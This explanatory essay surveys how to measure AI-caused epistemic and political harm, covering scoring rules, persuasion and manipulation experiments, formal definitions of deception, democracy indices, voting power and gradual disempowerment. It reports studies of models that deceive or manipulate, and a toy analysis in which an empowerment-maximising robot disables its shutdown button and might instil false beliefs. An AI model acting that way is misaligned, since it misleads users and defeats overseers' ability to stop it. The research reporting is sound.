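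### Four kinds of epistemic harm

The simplest kind is a *false belief*, such as believing that a medicine is safe when it isn't.

*Misplaced confidence* means being more or less sure of something than the evidence warrants, even if the belief is true. Suppose ten equally good studies address a question, five on each side, and each doubles the odds in favour of the side it supports. Someone who starts at 50% and reads all ten should stay at 50%. If a chatbot accurately describes only the five that favour her view, and she takes them for all the evidence, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with her. In the model, she could become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs even when the chatbot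 made no false claims, and even when she knew it might be sycophantic.

*Deception* depends on how a false belief came about. A chatbot that merely repeats an error from its training data spreads a false belief without deceiving anyone.

*Loss of the ability to judge* can occur even when all of a person's current beliefs are true. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a doctor who adopts an AI system's diagnoses without understanding them and stops using her own medical reasoning. If the system is more accurate than she is, she will be right more often, but she may no longer notice when it is wrong. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this bypassing of evaluation as the core harm of language models, ahead of the falsehoods they produce. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a possible society in which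 people depend on AI in this way for whole fields they can no longer follow.

### Scoring a belief

A *scoring rule* gives a penalty to a stated probability once the truth is known. Let p be a person's *credence* in a statement, meaning how probable she thinks it is. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. A lower score is better under both rules.

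Both rules are *proper*, which means that a person expects the lowest penalty when she states her real credence. If her real credence is q and she states p, her expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so she does best with p = q. With simple absolute error, p = q is not always best. Someone who is 70% sure would expect an error of 0.42 if she said 70%, but only 0.30 if she claimed to be certain.

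Suppose that a chatbot lowers two people's credence in a true statement:

| Credence falls | Increase in Brier score | Increase in log score |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.7 to 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| from 0.10 to 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.30 |

The fall from 0.7 to 0.4 is worse by the Brier score, but the fall from 0.10 to 0.01 is about four times as bad by the log score. A specification that allowed the Brier score to rise by at most 0.2 would forbid only the first fall, and one that allowed the log score to rise by at most 1 would forbid only the second.

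The rules disagree because they give different weights to the decisions that depend on a belief. Suppose that the statement is "a flood is coming", and that some precaution is worth taking only if the probability of a flood is above t. We can scale the stakes so that skipping the precaution before a flood costs 1 − t and taking it needlessly costs t. If a person's credence falls from p to p′, she drops exactly those precautions whose t lies between p′ and p. If the flood comes, her total loss is

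∫ from p′ to p of (1 − t) · w(t) dt

where w(t) is the importance of decisions with threshold t. Setting w(t) = 2 gives the Brier score, which treats all thresholds as equally important. Setting w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score, which puts most weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. A threshold near 0 is typical of cheap precautions against disasters, such as moving documents upstairs. Nothing in the mathematics determines which decisions matter more, just as nothing in bank records determines how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person.

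Scoring rules can also detect a loss of judgment if researchers apply them to the right beliefs. The doctor's diagnoses would score well while she had the AI system, so researchers would have to score the diagnoses she makes without it.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

To limit harm to beliefs, an engineer would also need to know how conversations change them. This is easier to study than a chatbot's effect on mood, because opinions change within minutes.

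In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

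Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.6 points more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added only 0.4 points. Of eight instructions on how to persuade, the most effective was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction.

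The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% with the other instructions. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, with about 30% of the claims inaccurate.

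In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. Bonuses of up to £1,000 went to the best performers in every group except the random laypeople. In the experiments on political attitudes, the shifts relative to a neutral conversation were:

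| Persuader | Number | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 12.9 |

The AI models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

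Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When 2,782 people in the 2026 experiments rated the issues again after five to ten months, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about giving.

The nearest thing to a dose in these experiments is the number of factual claims in a conversation. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. In the 2026 study, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Limiting the length and speed of the AI models' messages cut their claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced their effect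 by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the reduction should have been about 7.5 points, so either extra claims matter less when there are already many, or the shift per claim differs between studies. Because the limit also made messages shorter and slower, the drop in claims may not explain the whole reduction. Still, the researchers assigned the conditions at random, which can't be done with traumatic events.

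An engineer could use such a curve to decide how many claims a chatbot may make, and so limit how far it moves opinions, but the cap would apply equally to propaganda and good teaching.

### When influence is harmful

If a participant's support for a housing policy rises from 40 to 53 because she learned something relevant, she has not been harmed. Her rating does not distinguish her from someone who reached 53 because of invented statistics. "The government should build more homes" also lacks the kind of truth value that a scoring rule needs, although some claims used to support it, such as how much rents rose last year, can be scored.

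When a statement is plainly true or false, researchers can measure whether a person's belief moved toward the truth or away from it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that language models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. A measure of influence alone would count both as the same. They also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and that later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

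Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, built direction into a measure they call *belief misalignment*:

misalignment = ( ‖φ − b_end‖ − ‖φ − b_start‖ ) / n

Here φ lists the facts as 1 for true and 0 for false, b lists the listener's credences, the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences, and n is the number of messages from the speaker. Suppose a house has no garage and a buyer starts with a credence of 0.5 that it has one. If one message from the seller raises this to 0.9, the misalignment is +0.4. If the message lowers it to 0.1 instead, the misalignment is −0.4, although the size of the change is the same.

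Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated with belief misalignment at 0.79 and with the size of the belief change at 0.74, a small difference for 60 dialogues. The misalignment measure was more clearly useful in training. When Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a model for low misalignment in the house-selling task, its misalignment score fell to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary version of the same model. However, the buyer was also a language model, so nobody observed what a human buyer would have believed.

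The measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses absolute error. This doesn't matter when the seller knows all the facts, as in the experiment. But a seller who is only 70% sure that the roof is sound would expect a better score for leaving the buyer certain of it than for leaving her 70% sure. Squaring the errors would remove this incentive to overstate.

### Deception and manipulation

A specification could instead forbid dishonest influence, however small its effect. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors gave a causal definition of deception for this purpose. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it as follows. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if

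- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

The definition infers beliefs and intentions from behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if, roughly, it chose its policy because it wanted that outcome, so it would be willing to switch to another policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

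In one of their examples, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S can defend or retreat, and T sees only which it does. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. If T attacks only when S retreats, a weak S gains 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. T then falsely believes that S is strong, because it acts as though it had seen that S is strong and would have attacked if it had seen that S is weak. S intends T not to attack, because it would be willing to retreat when weak if T were not going to attack either way. S also doesn't count as believing that it is strong, since it would defend whether it was strong or weak. S has therefore deceived T, although it made no statement.

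Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks these conditions in every possible state of a game. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and in both test games the agent learned the best honest policy. They also tried removing S's ability to influence T during training, which prevents all influence, including teaching. The method worked in the game above but failed in a game where S could gain only by influencing T's decision, honestly or not, because S then learned nothing.

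This specification is as exact as the one for head injury, and a verifier could use it in a world model of this size. The verifier checks whether φ is true in the model, which is easy in a game whose rules the researchers wrote. The specification would not flag a chatbot that sincerely spreads errors, however many people it misleads.

The test for belief is also hard to apply to language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that models often choose words partly at random, so a single false answer may not reflect any preference for deceiving.

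One way around this is to define deception without intention. *AI Deception* (2025) counts an AI system's behaviour as deception if it leads someone to believe something false and act in ways that benefit the system. These effects are easier to observe than intention, but a verifier still has to know which beliefs are false. Researchers also haven't settled on one definition. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

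Manipulation is easier to separate from the question of truth. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons a person can consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often works covertly or exploits emotional weaknesses to get past her scrutiny. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use *process harm* for damage to a person's reasoning and *outcome harm* for any bad belief or decision that results. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative techniques, others talked to a version with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards.

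In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or a false sense of urgency, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Both versions changed beliefs about policy more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. In the finance task, however, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing views more than the other version did. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. The number of manipulative cues is therefore a poor predictor of belief change. But if the harm lies in being manipulated, counting cues comes close to measuring it, and a developer can limit them without deciding who is right about the policy.

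### With and without an agreed truth

| What the specification limits | Needs an agreed truth? | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy of the user's beliefs | Yes | Lost ability to judge |
| Deception, by the causal definition | Yes | Sincere errors |
| False claims by the chatbot | Yes, for each claim | One-sided selection of true claims |
| Manipulative cues | No | Misleading but calm arguments |
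| Size of belief change | No | Any harm below the limit |

Sometimes a test's designers can set the correct answer themselves. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives an assistant a paragraph containing one planted error and checks whether the assistant corrects it. For other questions, designers can rely on records or well-established science.

Forecasts can also be checked against an agreed truth once the outcome is known. A developer could record users' forecasts of next year's inflation before and after they talk to a chatbot, then score both a year later. A single forecast shows little. If an event's true probability is 0.7 and the chatbot moves a user's estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, her Brier score will still get worse 30% of the time. The average improvement is 0.04, and a typical 95% confidence interval would exclude zero only after about 80 independent forecasts of this kind.

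Where no agreed truth exists or is expected, a designer could use a range of defensible views instead, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for uncertain world models. If the right credence is q, holding credence p adds (p − q)² to a user's expected Brier penalty. If experts' views range from 0.2 to 0.8, the largest added penalty is 0.09 for a user at 0.5 and 0.36 for a user at 0.8. A limit on the worst-case penalty would therefore push everyone towards the middle, and it would count moving a user to 0.8 as harm even if the experts at 0.8 had the better evidence.

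Another option is to let users hear the opposing case afterwards and measure how much of the change in belief remains. If users drop a belief at the first good objection, they probably had little reason to hold it. But if people are persuaded in large part by the number of claims, a second advocate who makes enough of them could also talk users out of a well-founded belief.

That leaves rules for how the chatbot argues. A developer could require it to check each factual claim, cite sources and present the strongest objection to its own position. Users can't be expected to check claims themselves. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Such rules would make many false beliefs less likely, but a guarantee based on them would cover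 only the chatbot's conduct. Two users could have the same well-sourced conversation about immigration and come away with opposite opinions, and the guarantee would not imply that either was right.

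## Political harm

*Political harm* is damage to the arrangements that let people choose and remove their governments and influence the decisions that affect them. For example, people who disagree about immigration can vote on it and still accept the result. Political scientists score how democratic countries are, mathematicians calculate how often each voter can change an outcome, and some AI researchers count the outcomes a person can bring about. A safety specification could set a limit on any of these measures.

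### From expert ratings to a democracy score

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a project at the University of Gothenburg that relies on about 4,200 country experts. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* explains that about five of them rate each country in each year, working independently. They answer narrow questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election, by choosing from an ordered list of defined answers. The model treats these ratings as noisy signs of a true level z that nobody can observe. In simplified form, the chance that expert r gives a rating of k or lower is

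P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τ_rk − β_r · z)

Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold τ_rk marks where this expert switches from rating k to the next one up, and β_r is her reliability. Suppose z is 0.5 and two experts both have a reliability of 1, but the lenient one starts giving 3s at a threshold of 0 and the strict one at 1. The lenient expert has a 69% chance of giving a 3 or higher, and the strict one has a 31% chance, although they see the same country. An expert whose ratings tend to move opposite to everyone else's gets a low β, so her ratings count for less. The model produces a range of plausible values for z, which widens when the experts disagree.

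V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index combines five scores between 0 and 1, for suffrage, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. It is the average of two numbers, a weighted mean of the scores and their product. With equal weights, for simplicity, a country that scores 0.8 on everything gets (0.8 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.56. A country with four perfect scores and completely fraudulent elections, scored 0, gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, though a plain average would rank the two countries equally. The uncertainty in the ratings carries through to the index, and V-Dem counts a difference between two index scores as significant when their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

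V-Dem reports that nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. WEXFO (2026), summarising the same report, says that democracy for the average world citizen is back at its 1978 level. This average gives more populous countries more weight.

### Is democracy declining?

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for democratic decline in facts that can be established with little judgment and found hardly any sign of it. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. More journalists are in prison than in 2000, but murders of journalists have declined since about 2008. Little and Meng suspect that growing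 news coverage of democratic decline has made V-Dem's experts more pessimistic.

The measurement model cannot distinguish a uniform increase in experts' strictness from a decline in democracy. If every expert becomes stricter by the same amount s, each threshold rises from τ to τ + s. With a reliability of 1, (τ + s) − z equals τ − (z − s), so the ratings are the same as if the country's level of democracy, z, had fallen by s.

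Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) concede in V-Dem's reply, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, that the model probably couldn't correct a shift that all experts made together, but they offer evidence that no such shift happened. Experts can revise their old ratings, and growing pessimism should lead them to revise downwards. Fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any rating in 2019 or later, and those who did showed no tendency towards pessimism. General pessimism should also lower scores everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries clearly declined, 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change. Freedom of expression was among the areas that fell most often, and the conduct of elections was among those that fell least.

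They also question the alternative. Little and Meng took some of their facts from a database of elections in which two coders agreed on between 58% and 98% of cases, depending on the question. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because coders can agree that a country has "democratic" in its name, as North Korea does, without showing that it is a democracy. A leader who controls the press and the courts may also have no need to stuff ballot boxes. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have turned to subtler methods, but they think anyone who claims this explains the whole gap needs stronger evidence.

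Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the charge of pessimism on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. About half, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.11 to +0.02). The same question significantly lowered their ratings of how local restaurants had changed, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can prevent a gloomy mood from affecting their judgments about their own subject. But one survey question adds little pessimism for people who have read about democratic decline for years, and the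 interval includes an effect on democracy ratings as large as the one on restaurant ratings.

*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reached an intermediate answer. It used observable facts to predict the experts' scores and found a decline in democracy that began later and was smaller than some of the indices suggest. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng agree with their critics that at least some countries have become less democratic.

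The dispute is partly about what democracy includes. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) calls the recent decline of democracy in the United States the most dramatic in American history, but describes elections as largely unaffected for now. A measure based on elections would show almost no decline, even with better election data.

If a designer required an AI system not to lower any country's Electoral Democracy Index by more than 0.05, the world model would have to predict how experts would rate the country, including any change in their standards. Since most countries show no significant change over ten years, the effect of a single AI system would usually be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty.

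### Votes and voting power

Concentration of power seems easier to measure, because anyone can count votes. But vote shares are a poor guide to power. Take a parliament with 100 seats, where a motion needs 51 votes to pass:

| Seats held by parties A, B and C | Chance that A, B and C can decide a vote | Concentration of seats |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.481 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 75%, 25%, 25% | 0.490 |
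| 51, 48, 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.491 |

The middle column gives each party's Banzhaf voting power, which is the chance that its vote determines the result if the other parties vote for or against at random. With 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two parties can pass a motion, so each party decides the result whenever the other two disagree. With 50, 49 and 1, parties B and C together are one vote short of a majority, and A decides the result unless both of them vote against. With 51 seats, A always decides.

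Party A has gone from equality to complete control by gaining two seats. But the sum of the squared seat shares in the last column, a standard measure of market concentration, has barely changed.

In the 1960s, Banzhaf drew attention to the governing board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass one, and the other three members could never affect the result, even though one of them had 18% of the votes.

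A verifier could calculate such numbers exactly and prove that no party's power exceeds some limit. The result would depend on the assumption that parties vote independently. If B and C in the first parliament both followed the advice of the same AI system, they would vote as a bloc of 51, and A could never change a result, even though the seats were divided as before. The world model must therefore describe how parties decide their votes. The measure also doesn't cover who drafts the motions or whether the government obeys them.

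### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

Some AI researchers define power without reference to votes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose AI systems whose objective is to preserve and increase human power. They define the power of person h in state s of the world as

W_h(s) = log₂ ( sum over g of V_h(s, g)^ζ )

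Here g runs over all the goals the person might have, and V_h(s, g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it. The parameter ζ, which they suggest setting to 2, gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. A person who can choose with certainty among four outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each choice succeeded only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and she would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

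The system combines different people's power by trying to keep the sum of 2^(−ξW_h) across people low, where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. (The full objective also covers later times.) Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1, so that no gain to one other person with at least two options can justify taking away someone's last choice between two options. This protection can fail when several other people gain. Three people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25, so the system would rank this outcome higher.

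In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), the same two researchers derive these formulas from axioms. They prove that gains to k other people with 1 bit each can never outweigh such a loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. The researchers accept that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights.

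The system needs a world model, a list of possible goals, a model of how people with limited rationality pursue them, and a decision about who counts as human. It doesn't need to infer what anyone actually wants, which is notoriously hard. Every goal on the list counts equally, however important it is. Suppose a mayor can choose among eight holidays and between two plans for her town, which makes 16 combinations, or 4 bits. If an AI system takes over the planning decision and offers her 32 holidays, she has 5 bits, so her measured power has risen even though she no longer governs anything.

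The evidence so far comes from very simple models. In the 2025 experiment, a robot shared a grid of cells with one simulated human, who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also analysed other toy cases mathematically, and found that the robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. The 2026 paper leaves empirical testing to a companion paper.

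Serving several people at once is harder. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested an assistant in 110 simulated layouts, each with a user and a bystander, using an older measure of empowerment. Maximising the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of them. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective helped the bystander in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest. That objective simply added the two people's empowerment, so a formula that favours the least powerful might do better.

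### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that would test any of these measures. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a hostile AI system or any single breakthrough. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to serve human interests. Each replacement may make sense to whoever makes it, because the AI system is cheaper or better. People might eventually still vote, and even be rich, but no longer influence important decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

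Suppose people hand over 5% of their remaining decisions every year. After 14 years they make fewer than half of them, and after 45 years fewer than a tenth. This would never violate a rule against losing more than 5% in a year. A designer could instead set a cumulative limit, such as requiring that people keep at least 80% of today's influence, and the choice of 80% would be no more arbitrary than many injury limits. But applying that limit requires a way to measure influence and attribute its loss. If one company withdrew its system, a competitor's would probably take its place, so by the counterfactual comparative account neither company harms anyone. This is the same preemption problem as in the cannonball example, applied to an industry.

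The exposure has no natural unit. Counting the decisions that AI systems make would give a parking permit the same weight as a declaration of war. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in people's actual use of chatbots, where researchers can count conversations. But that count doesn't capture competition, which is how the paper connects these conversations to the wider scenario. It describes teams of people and AI systems displacing people who work alone, even when the teams' output fits human values less well.

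There are also few cases to compare. The world has about 200 countries, but they trade with and imitate one another and increasingly use the same few AI models, so they provide much less evidence than 200 independent trials would. None has yet handed most of its government to AI. The nearest precedent may be states that live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes such states less democratic, and the comparison is limited because AI, unlike oil, can also advise ministers.

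Nobody can rerun a country's history with a different level of AI use. Researchers could randomly assign AI advisers to some town councils and measure whether residents' complaints still change decisions. This would test one link in the argument, but it would not show what happens when the courts, the tax office and most employers change at the same time, because the councils in the experiment would still belong to a society that depends on people.

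Delay makes all of this worse, because if the effects took 20 years to appear, developers would have replaced the systems responsible many times over. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice the loss of control until they have already given up authority, and says that the concept still needs a formal definition even in military settings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong) but does not specify how influence is distributed among people. It also counts disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring influence remains, which no study of finite length can observe.

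None of this shows that Kulveit and colleagues are wrong, since a warning can be reasonable without a dose-response curve. Fearnley and colleagues would leave systemic harm out of safety assessments, but they still think other institutions should deal with it. Without a curve, however, the only conservative limit a verifier could apply would forbid most uses of AI in public life.

### Contested concepts

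Even with perfect data, people would disagree about what to measure. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts cause disputes that neither evidence nor clearer language can settle. Such a concept expresses approval of something with several parts, which people can rank differently. Democracy was one of his examples. Some people judge it mainly by whether a majority can remove the government, others by whether all citizens have an equal chance of holding office, and others by how actively citizens take part in politics. Each group can defend its ranking with good arguments and knows that others reject it.

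If Gallie is right, a fixed definition of political harm favors one political view over others. Suppose a court strikes down a law that 70% of voters support because it restricts a minority's right to protest. On a majoritarian view the court has damaged democracy, and on a liberal view it has protected it. A harm predicate must return true or false, so it has to match one view or the other. Heitzig and Potham try to stay neutral by counting all possible goals, but their choice of ξ determines how much the gains of many can outweigh the loss of one, which is close to what the majoritarian and the liberal disagree about.

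One reply is that many violations are not contested. Hardly anyone who believes in elections defends removing eligible voters from the register, and a designer can write this prohibition as a formal rule: for every person v, if v is eligible, the system does not delete v. In an invented example, a system cleans a register of 5 million names, 50,000 of which belong to people who have died. If its matching rule wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the living, it will remove 4,950 eligible voters. A verifier could bound that number, given a reliable bound on the error rate, or the designer could forbid all deletions and leave the 50,000 names of dead people on the register. Banned parties and suspended elections are similarly easy to recognise.

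However, narrow rules miss much political harm. If a legislature takes the vote away from people with criminal convictions, they are no longer eligible, so deleting them from the electoral roll doesn't violate the specification. Even changes to term limits are an ambiguous sign of harm. Knutsen and colleagues note that Rafael Correa abolished them in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan introduced them in Turkey as he centralised authority. Little and Meng's index of violations such as suspended elections stayed stable for 20 years, so a specification limited to those violations would have detected little of the decline that V-Dem reports.

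Another reply is to require several rival definitions to hold together. If H₁ is harm on the majoritarian definition and H₂ is harm on the liberal one, then

P(H₁ or H₂) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂)

so a verifier that limits each to 1% has limited the chance of either to 2%, without deciding which definition is correct. This works well when the definitions mostly overlap. It fails for an AI system that advises the court in the example, because striking down the law violates one definition and upholding it violates the other. The designer could instead count as harm only what every definition condemns. But if one of the definitions concerns only elections, that rule would ignore most of what V-Dem describes in the United States.

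## Whether a measured relation holds once people act on it

Even if people agree on what counts as harm, a measured relation between exposure and harm may not last. A skull breaks at the same acceleration whether or not a regulator has published a limit, but patients, voters and companies can learn of a limit and change what they do. This is a reason to expect measured relations to last longer for bodily injury than for harms that depend on how people and institutions behave.

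### Goodhart's law, looping effects and concept creep

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (original wording, quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Suppose prices have long risen in step with the amount of money in bank accounts, and a government tries to hold down prices by limiting those accounts. Banks and their customers can switch to forms of credit that the limit doesn't cover, and prices will stop following the accounts. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the original correlation may have been real. If it depended on the institutions of the time, more data from the same period would not have revealed the problem.

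The philosopher Ian Hacking described a *looping effect*, in which classifying people, unlike classifying quarks, changes them, so that they are no longer quite the kind of people researchers set out to study. In *Kinds of People* (2006), he calls them "moving targets". *Issues in the Rhetoric of Science* gives the example of a patient diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, who often comes to behave like other people with that diagnosis.

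The patient in this example comes to fit her diagnosis better. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, argues that the debate about Hacking has focused on instability and cannot account for the problems that such stabilising feedback causes. If patients learned from their diagnosis which symptoms to report, questionnaire scores would match the diagnosis more closely every year, and researchers might take this as evidence of construct validity. Feedback can also make a diagnosis fit people less well. Tsou (2025), in a critical study of Hacking's account, describes how people diagnosed with depression might come to express it as guilt, which could require a revised classification. A fixed cut-off on a depression questionnaire would then no longer identify the same people.

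*Concept creep* is a change in what a word covers. Haslam (2016) argues in *Concept Creep* that psychology's concepts of harm have expanded "horizontally" to new kinds of experience and "vertically" to milder ones. One of his six examples is "trauma", which once meant a physical wound, then came to include psychological injury, and now often covers less extreme events. Such a change can affect a guarantee even if nobody's experience changes. Suppose distress follows a normal distribution and "harm" means distress at least two standard deviations above the average, which 2.3% of people have. If the accepted threshold falls to 1.5 standard deviations, 6.7% of the same people count as harmed.

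A specification can avoid this by citing a dated definition, as an engineer can cite a particular edition of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The proof would remain valid, but after some years the definition might no longer match what people mean by harm.

### The small-overlap crash test

Car safety is a test of whether bodily harm avoids these problems. Since 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, has rated cars by crashing them into a deformable barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 40% of the front hitting the barrier. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, reports that drivers of cars rated good in this test have 74% lower odds of dying in a head-on collision than drivers of cars rated poor.

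By 2012 virtually all vehicles had good ratings, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS researchers found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured people in the front seats of good-rated vehicles were *small-overlap* crashes, in which only a front corner of the vehicle hits something, such as a tree. IIHS therefore added a test in which 25% of the front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at the same speed. Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, 2 were rated good, 1 acceptable, 4 marginal and 4 poor (Insurance Journal, 2012). Early in the programme, only about 10% of all vehicles tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor (IIHS, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023).

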